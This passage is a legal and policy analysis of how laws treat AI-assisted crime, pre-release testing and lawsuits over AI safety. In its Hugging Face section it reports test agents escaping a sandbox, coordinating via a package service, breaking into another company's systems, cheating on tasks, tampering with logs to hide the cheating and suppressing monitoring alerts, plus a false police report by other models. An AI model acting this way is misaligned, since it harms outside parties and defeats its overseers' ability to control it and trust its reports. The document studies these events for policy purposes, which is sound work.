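Two of the four risks named in the EU code, weapons and cyber offence, clearly cover some crimes. The code defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it might cover a scam aimed at millions but would not cover one with a single victim. The code also lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples of other risks to consider.

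California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person does everything else. It covers murder, assault, extortion and theft only if the model commits them with no meaningful human oversight, which METR summarises as "autonomously". Theft includes theft by false pretences, which covers a good deal of fraud. In every case the incident must also pass the law's harm threshold, for example by causing over $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois target the same risks.

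| | Hiroshima code | EU code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Listed risk | Named risk | Covered above the harm threshold |
| Fraud | Only as "criminal misuse" | Perhaps harmful manipulation, if it targets very many people | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and one incident passes the harm threshold |
| Extortion by a human user | "Criminal misuse"; a listed risk if it involves hacking | Cyber offence if it involves hacking, otherwise not named | Not covered, however large the loss |
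| Sexual abuse images | Only as "criminal misuse" | An example of a further risk to consider | Not covered |

Suppose a gang uses a model to write malicious software, shuts down several ports with it and demands a ransom, causing $2 billion in losses. A developer that follows the EU code should have considered this risk. Under California's SB 53, it would not count as a catastrophic risk, because people ran the attack. It might count if the gang had given an AI agent the goal and left it alone for a week. More crimes could therefore come under SB 53 as criminals hand over more of the work to AI, without any change to the law.

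A developer can comply with California's SB 53 without checking whether its model helps people commit fraud. The law's narrow list of risks is defensible, because the legislature was concerned with disasters and ordinary criminal law already covers crimes such as blackmail.

### Three ways to test for criminal help

A capability test gives the model tasks that a criminal would need to complete and counts the successes. For hacking, testers can build a practice network and record whether the model breaks in. This works well because few people have the skill and the result is easy to check. The method is poorly suited to fraud, because a model that can write a convincing letter for a bank can also write one for a scammer posing as the bank. Almost any modern chatbot would therefore get a high score, and that score would be little evidence of whether fraud will increase.

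A test of safeguards measures how often forbidden requests get through. If a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the criminal is no better than the red team at getting past the safeguards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can reduce the danger by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, but it can't do this once it has published the weights.

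Neither test measures how much difference the model makes to somebody who already has a search engine. For that, researchers run a controlled trial, which the EU code calls a human uplift study:

1. They recruit people who resemble the likely offenders, for example science graduates with no experience of dangerous germs.
2. They divide these people at random into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model, usually without its safeguards.
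3. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. The task is usually a written plan or a harmless substitute for the real crime.
4. Graders who don't know which people had the model mark the results.

The difference between the groups is an estimate of how much the model helps. This estimate can be too low if the participants are bad at using AI or don't try very hard, and too high if the task leaves out the hardest part of the crime.

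### Two trials in biology

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and released it with stronger safeguards than it used for Sonnet 4.

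A person with a good plan still has a lot of practical work to do to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site, tested practical work rather than planning. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks relevant to making a virus. About four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) with the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

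The Active Site result is only slightly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of December 2026. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's trial is a good reason not to treat a score for a written plan as a measure of what people could do in a laboratory.

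A pre-release duty that only requires evaluation would allow tests based on either laboratory work or written plans. A developer could choose laboratory work to get low scores, or written plans to get an early warning. The EU code is stricter because it requires tests to predict how a model will behave outside testing, but researchers do not yet know how well either method predicts this.

### A trial with 20 people in each group

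Suppose a developer runs a trial with 20 people in each group. Four succeed without the model (20%) and nine succeed with it (45%), a gain of 25 percentage points.

To see how far chance could explain this, the developer first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary if it repeated the trial with different people:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.143, or 14.3 points.

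The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

25 ± 28, or about −3 to 53 points.

The interval includes both zero and 53, so the trial doesn't show that the model helps, but it can't rule out that the model helps enormously. The developer could truthfully write in its model report that it found "no statistically significant" help, while a critic could truthfully write that the success rate more than doubled. An honest report would give both success rates and the interval.

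The trial was too small. If the true gain is 25 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 50 people in each group, or almost 300 in each to detect a gain of 10 points that often. Finding that many people with the right background takes time, and the developer may have a newer model before the trial ends.

The burden of proof determines what a developer should do after an unclear result. If it may release the model unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous, a small trial makes release easier, because small trials rarely show anything. That same trial is a reason not to release if the developer has to show that the model is safe. The EU code leans towards making the developer show safety, since it requires a safety margin for what tests may have missed. In California, the burden depends on the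 developer's own framework.

### Why testing for child sexual abuse images can be a crime

Testers can usually replace a dangerous task with a harmless one. They can't do this fully for child sexual abuse material, because the image itself is illegal. If a tester requests such an image, a refusal produces nothing illegal, but if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image and may have stored it on a company computer. A developer therefore risks breaking the law whenever its test finds a problem.

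The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked" from such testing or face significant legal risk, and that they can't find out when their safeguards fail. The same applied to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Developers can avoid the problem with some partial tests, such as searching their training data for known abuse images or sending forbidden requests through their filters with the image generator switched off. But these tests can't show what the generator would produce if a request got past the filters.

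The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, suspend it or withdraw it. They can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which searches for abuse images online, could become authorised testers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence to apply there too.

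Before anyone can test under the Act, both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers must then authorise each tester. A developer that relied on the Act alone to start testing would still be taking a legal risk.

The UK also permits this testing without requiring it. Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment, published by the UK Parliament, that would have required online services to assess the risk of people using them to create such images. Services regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within two working days. The enacted section does not include this duty. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported at the time that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Their concern seems justified, since a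 developer that doesn't want to know what its model can do doesn't have to ask for authorisation.

Two new British offences concern the tools themselves. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images could go to prison for up to five years. This section was not yet in force in August. The UK government says in a factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose. The Act's wording mostly supports this, because a general image model isn't "made or adapted" for abuse. But people who possess or supply such a program have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what it was, so in a borderline case a company could be better off not checking what its model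 can do.

Section 99, in force since 29 June, covers tools for making fake intimate images of a person and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A developer charged under it can defend itself by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. This would be hard to prove without having tested the safeguards. However, the offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the developer had made or supplied the tool for creating intimate images, so most general-purpose chatbots probably fall outside it.

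### The EU ban on tools that make sexual abuse images

The EU bans some AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added these two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, systems already on the market are not exempt. Unlike Article 55, the prohibitions have no compute threshold, so they can apply to a small "nudification" app as well as to a frontier developer's chatbot.

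Press summaries can make the ban sound either absolute or limited to apps built for abuse. For companies that put a system on the market, it applies in two cases:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

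In the second case, the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The developer must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or others report. A general image generator that could make such images is therefore legal if its safeguards are good enough. A person or company that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

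"Reliably prevent" sounds close to a guarantee, but under the softer wording of recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts might meet the recital's standard but not the article's, because a service with a million such attempts would still produce 1,000 illegal images. A developer would be unwise to rely on the recital alone, since the article prevails. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

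The condition about technical modification matters most for open models. Suppose a developer publishes an image model with a filter that anyone can turn off in the settings. Turning it off is hardly a significant modification, so the developer needs other safeguards, such as removing sexual images from the training data. If someone then retrains the model on thousands of abuse images, the original developer has a good argument that it is not responsible for the result. The person who offers the retrained model in the EU would break the ban, because the model's purpose is now to generate abuse images.

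The ban in Article 5 creates an indirect duty to evaluate. It does not require providers to submit proof that their systems meet the standard, or even to run a test, although Euronews (2026) reported that all providers must "prove" this by 2 December. But in practice, a developer can't know whether an outcome is "reproducible" without trying to produce it, and the word "demonstrably" in the recital suggests that the developer should have evidence.

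A developer can meet this duty fairly easily for intimate images of adults, because its testers can use pictures of colleagues who have given explicit consent. Recital 13 allows red-teaming for child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence. In a member state without such a defence, a developer would still have to show that its safeguards work, but could not run the most direct test of them. An EU-wide rule on authorised testing, like the rule Britain is setting up, would remove this conflict.

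The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 7% would be €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for skipping an evaluation required by Article 55. National authorities can also remove a product from the market.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the bans as "purported to address real harms" and criticises legislators for rushing them when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The second criticism seems more serious, because images made abroad with an exported tool can show people in the EU and circulate there.

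### Regulating the developer or prosecuting the criminal

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 addresses AI-assisted crime through prosecution rather than a duty to evaluate. As printed in the Federal Register, it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during such a break-in to further another crime. The laws it lists cover identity fraud, computer crime and fraud by electronic communication.

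Section 4 creates no new offence and requires nothing of developers before release. It also covers less than its heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", suggests. For example, its priorities don't include fraud committed without hacking, such as using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters. The word "anyone" could in theory include a developer whose own agents break into another company's computers. However, the main computer crime law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove if the agents had escaped from a test.

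One argument for concentrating on criminals is about responsibility. A fraudster decides to commit fraud, while the developer supplies a tool that most people use honestly. The G7 also notes in its code that hacking abilities can be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include in a system. Finally, developers have to predict crimes, perhaps from a trial with 20 people in each group, whereas prosecutors deal with crimes that have already happened.

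Preventive measures also burden honest users. Suppose 100 out of every million requests come from criminals, and a filter blocks 99% of those requests but also 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 criminal requests and 9,999 harmless ones, about a hundred for each criminal one. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified to prevent a biological attack, but probably not to prevent a few scam letters.

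The case for a duty on developers is that prosecution comes after the harm and often never happens, because the criminal may be anonymous or live in a country that won't extradite. A single release can equip thousands of offenders, and police would have to find each of them, while the developer can fix a model on its own servers once for everybody. Only the developer can examine the model before any criminal has it.

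British figures give this argument some support. Making AI-generated abuse images was already illegal in the UK, yet the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% in a year, which implies a count of 13 the year before. The count depends partly on how hard the charity looked, but a rise this large is hard to explain that way, so the threat of prosecution seems not to have prevented the growth. Testing might not have prevented it either, because the UK government says offenders retrain ordinary models on abuse images. A developer's test of the original model might not reveal what a retrained copy could do.

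Governments can prosecute offenders and also place duties on developers. The EU regulation explicitly allows criminal prosecution alongside its bans, and the UK punishes people who build abuse tools while preparing to let developers test whether their models could be used this way. The case for a duty on developers is strongest for biological weapons, because prosecution after an attack would come too late to prevent the harm, and for child sexual abuse images, which have almost no legitimate use, so a filter can block them with little effect on honest users. It is weakest for ordinary fraud, because the developer can't easily tell a dishonest letter from an honest one and the police have a victim and a payment to trace.

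Hacking ability is harder to assess, because a model that finds software flaws for criminals also finds them for the people who fix them. Testing before release can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether the model is too dangerous, because the developer can give defenders access first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, but a law that only punishes hackers would not have required Anthropic to do so.

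## Lawsuits over safety promises and unsafe testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI in November under two general laws that don't mention AI. One prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

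### What a claimant has to prove

Three kinds of claim matter most in lawsuits over safety promises and unsafe testing. The details differ between US states, and the table covers California law.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statement | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable members of the public | The state, without showing that anyone relied on it; private claimants only if they lost money or property because of it |
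| Public nuisance | The defendant's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that many people share | Mainly public authorities |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused harm | Whoever suffered the harm |

A developer that says "We test our models in sealed environments" is making a statement of fact, which is misleading if the environments are not actually sealed, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be deceptive.

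A broken pledge is harder to sue over. Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test every new model, then stops the outside testing two years later. The promise was false when made only if the company never meant to keep it. The claimant has a better case if the promise stayed on the company's website after the testing stopped, because it was then an inaccurate description of what the company did.

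Nuisance does not depend on a promise, so a developer that has never mentioned safety can still be liable for one.

In a negligence case, even a purely advisory published code can help show what a careful developer would have done. For example, someone harmed when a test escapes containment could cite the Hiroshima code's advice to test in secure environments. But California courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, and a hacked company may have suffered no other kind.

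Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit, adds a less common claim, negligent undertaking. A company that undertakes to protect other people must use reasonable care if they rely on that protection or if its carelessness increases the danger. Under this claim, a public safety promise could create a duty of care.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true abilities. Each agent (a model that uses tools and carries out long tasks by itself) was supposed to work in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet.

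OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that agents stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and found a way through it to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and took over parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, using previously unknown flaws and login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

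Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring also checked their method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check their method, so the break-in gained them nothing.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that some tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate.

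OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July security staff found that agents had taken control of the package service. They closed the routes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

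Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

### Harm from the test itself

Most of the duties described so far rely on testing to prevent harm from a model's release, but in the Hugging Face incident the testing itself caused the damage. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty to publish test results by the day of release would never have applied to it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to a generation that OpenAI opened to the public on 9 July, in the middle of the incident.

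Stricter rules on evaluation can make testing riskier. To bring out a model's full hacking abilities, as the EU code requires, testers may have to give it good tools and few restrictions. OpenAI reports that the protections on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which would mean that its researchers were using a less supervised system than its customers were.

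This incident is a reason to attach a duty of containment to every duty to evaluate, because a developer could keep a pledge to red-team its models thoroughly and still cause a similar one. The Hiroshima code comes close to such a duty with its advice on secure environments, but nobody can enforce it directly. The incident is not a reason to test less, since a company that released such a model untested would learn about its abilities from its customers or from the people those customers harmed.

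Nuisance and negligence don't have this gap, because neither depends on whether a product has reached the market. A chemical company that poisons a river during an experiment can be liable even if it never sold the chemical.

### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI's for-profit company and its non-profit foundation in San Francisco on 16 November. Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

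He challenges OpenAI's promises about testing. He says the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and used sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage. He alleges that it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs of escape. The events of May and June support his claim that it missed signs. Whether the statements were deceptive will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A court could accept that "robust" monitoring failed once, but it would be unlikely to accept that oversight was constant.

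The two sides also differ about who discovered the attack. According to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. That version reflects only slightly better on OpenAI's monitoring, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier and Hugging Face had announced it publicly on 16 July.

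Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and Bonta uses all three words. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, sets out how:

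- **Fraudulent:** OpenAI's statements about safety, and also the agents' own deception, such as using stolen credentials and impersonating people.
- **Unfair:** developing highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk.
- **Unlawful:** creating a public nuisance.

The claim about the agents' deception is unusual because a court would have to decide whether a company commits fraud when its software impersonates a user and no employee knows. The unfairness claim could matter more for other developers because it requires neither a false statement nor a release. If it succeeds, every developer that does business in California will in effect have a duty to test safely.

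The state argues that the break-ins were a nuisance because they obstructed other people's use of their property, and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone in California with a device connected to the internet. OpenAI admits the break-ins, but they affected only a few organisations. The alleged danger extends to the whole public, though most of that harm has not happened. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That precedent helps Bonta more on OpenAI's knowledge of the risk than on the harm, because the lead was already on the walls of many houses.

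### Orders, penalties and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. Vinyas finds the request "somewhat underspecified", and a judge would have to turn it into concrete rules, for example on isolating test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it gained unfairly, surrender profits from the practices and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

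The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Courts have counted generously before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, on the basis of the number of marketing communications.

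OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions.

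The first part of this reply is a weak legal defence. Other companies' similar failures don't make a statement true, and common industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care. The second part is more useful to OpenAI, because a judge may see little need for an order against practices that have already stopped. Bonta argues that they haven't stopped, because OpenAI is still developing more capable models and reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

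Four non-profit organisations sued five developers together four days before California filed its lawsuit. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The incidents it cites include some involving Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike California, the non-profits must first show that they themselves lost money or property.

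### Why California did not rely on SB 53

The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53, and Vinyas lists no claim under SB 53 either. The omission may seem odd because only Bonta can enforce SB 53's penalties, and he accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, which sounds like the conduct SB 53 punishes.

His office has not publicly explained the choice, but SB 53's terms suggest some reasons. The break-in fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm. The internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not be part of the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding. The state would also have had trouble showing that OpenAI had to report the incident.

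The remedies probably mattered too. SB 53 provides for fines, while the general laws let a judge order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. If the main aim was to change OpenAI's practices, the general laws were the better choice even if an SB 53 claim was available. Bonta might still have argued that the statements about sandboxes violated SB 53 by misleading the public about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, and he could try to add that claim later.

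Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Vinyas's list contains no claim under it, although such an agreement should be easier to enforce than a statement on a company's website.

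### Florida's case about a released product

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, five weeks before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and as safe for teenagers while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters.

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in Florida's suit against the company. Four allege deceptive and unfair practices, and a fifth alleges fraudulent misrepresentation. Negligence and product liability account for two counts each, and the last is for public nuisance. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was adding safeguards for minors, including a tool that estimates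 a user's age (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

Deception is easier to prove about a product on sale than about a company's testing. Parents saw the advertisements and could have relied on them, but few people outside the industry chose ChatGPT because of OpenAI's sandboxes. Florida could also sue under product liability if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. It would then have to prove that a defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

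Causation is harder to prove in Florida's case than in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own report traces step by step to its agents. Florida has to show that talking to a chatbot contributed to a shooter's own decision. If internal tests before release had shown the model encouraging self-harm and OpenAI had advertised it to families anyway, this would support both the deception and the negligence claims.

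Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share long identical passages. Vinyas reports that most of these suits also use the agent incidents, mainly to argue that OpenAI hid them from its customers. According to Vinyas, the demands in the various state suits go as far as halting the evaluation or development of new models until third parties have verified the guardrails. A court that granted this would create a kind of prior approval for one company. Halting evaluation would also be awkward, because OpenAI needs to evaluate its models to comply with the EU AI Act.

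### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

These cases draw evidence from AI companies' own statements. Bonta uses OpenAI's published account of its agents suppressing alerts, and OpenAI's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The non-profits quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise promising nothing specific and publishing as little as possible.

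An honest warning carries some legal risk. The non-profits use Amodei's candid warning to show that the companies knew of the danger, and knowledge can count against a defendant in nuisance and negligence too. The usual reply, that an honest company can speak freely because deception law punishes only misleading statements, is therefore only partly right.

Companies can't always stay silent about safety. SB 53 makes safety frameworks and model reports compulsory for large developers, and securities law requires companies to disclose important risks when they register a share sale. The non-profits also quote Anthropic's warning to investors, made in such a registration, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

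However, these laws require little about accidents during testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a long technical report on the break-in or give METR's researchers access. Voluntary disclosures like these are the most useful to other developers, but also the easiest for a company to stop making.

OpenAI has shown little sign so far of giving them up. It published both the October account and the November research after Bonta opened his investigation. But that is only two months of evidence from one company already under close scrutiny, and lawyers' advice may take longer to have an effect. Litigation can also reveal facts that companies have withheld. If Xinhua's figures are right, the state's investigation uncovered more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

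Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by keeping prompt and complete reports of testing incidents out of lawsuits for damages, as long as claimants could still prove the underlying facts by other means. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of such lawsuits, which makes it easier for airlines to cooperate with investigators. California also bars claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so they should not be able to use OpenAI's new safeguards for that purpose.

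## Voluntary commitments and legal duties compared

The pledges, codes and statutes overlap, so a developer planning a worldwide release has to work out which ones apply to it. Two invented chatbots serve as examples here. Developer A earned $200 million last year and trained Model A, which has 200 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Developer B earned $3 billion and trained Model B, which has a trillion parameters, on 50 trillion tokens.

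### Two models under every regime

Several of the laws depend on training compute, which is again roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. This gives:

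- Model A: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations
- Model B: 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations

The formula overestimates the training compute of "mixture of experts" models if it counts all their parameters, because these models use only some of them for each token. If Model B used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would have taken only about 3 × 10^25 operations, too few for the US state laws to apply.

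Suppose that both developers have signed every voluntary text and open their chatbots to the public worldwide in February 2027. Neither has trained a larger model.

| Instrument | Model A before release | Model B before release | Owed to | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Internal and external tests | Same | The public | None |
| White House pledge, 2023 | Red-teaming, if the model beats the company's previous best | Same | The public | None |
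| Canada's code | Risk assessment, varied tests, third-party audit | Same | The public | None |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment, if the model counts as frontier | Risk assessment against the company's own thresholds | The public | None |
| EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation, adversarial tests, safeguards, documentation | Same | AI Office | A: €15 million; B: 3% of turnover, or $90 million |
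| EU Code of Practice | About four weeks of testing, external evaluators, model report | Same | AI Office | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Safety framework and model report | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | More detailed framework, model report, disclosure statement | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
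| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Disclosure statement and model report; framework from 2028 | The public and the state | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day without a statement |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access, if the model passes a secret cyber threshold | Same | Federal agencies | None in the order |
| China | Security assessment and filing | Same | Internet regulator | Suspension of the service |
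| South Korea | Notice that the product uses AI, check for high-impact use | Same, plus a risk assessment if the law's other two conditions hold | Users and the science ministry | 30 million won; for the assessment, only after a disobeyed order |
| Japan | No particular document | Same | Nobody | None |

Developer A has the same duties as developer B in the EU but none in the three US states. It could train Model A on four times as much data, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and still have no duties in those states. Revenue also affects a developer's duties. If developer B had earned only $200 million, California would have required just a short report from it.

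California's maximum fine for one violation equals about three hours of developer B's revenue, while the EU's maximum equals eleven days. For developer A, 3% of turnover would be only $6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead. That is at least 7% of its revenue, so the EU can fine the smaller company a larger share of its revenue.

### The argument for binding duties

Supporters of binding duties reason roughly as follows:

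1. Careful testing costs time, and competitors that skip it gain customers.
2. A company under this pressure can drop a voluntary promise.
3. Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps its promises.
4. Careful testing will therefore become normal only if the law requires it.

If an extra month of testing cost developer B 1% of its annual revenue, it would lose $30 million, thirty times California's maximum fine for one violation. But companies sometimes accept such costs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents.

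Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic and Dario Amodei replied. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a lot of business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of Mythos. Calvin's list of criticisms included the latest version of Anthropic's safety framework, which drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The two lists are compatible, because competition may have made leading companies less willing to promise caution in advance even though it has not stopped them from being careful.

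There is better evidence that companies drop promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to announce 64% of the material changes clearly and didn't mention 30% at all. Weakenings lacked a clear announcement more often than strengthenings did (70% versus 52%). The 75% figure may be somewhat high, because Zhu counted a change that went in both directions as a weakening. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded independently.

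Making the frameworks legally binding hasn't fully solved this problem. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change but not to list what changed, and Zhu argues that they should have to publish such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies when it revises its main framework. The promise about revisions in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework follows SB 53 almost word for word. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so readers can't check the company's description of the changes.

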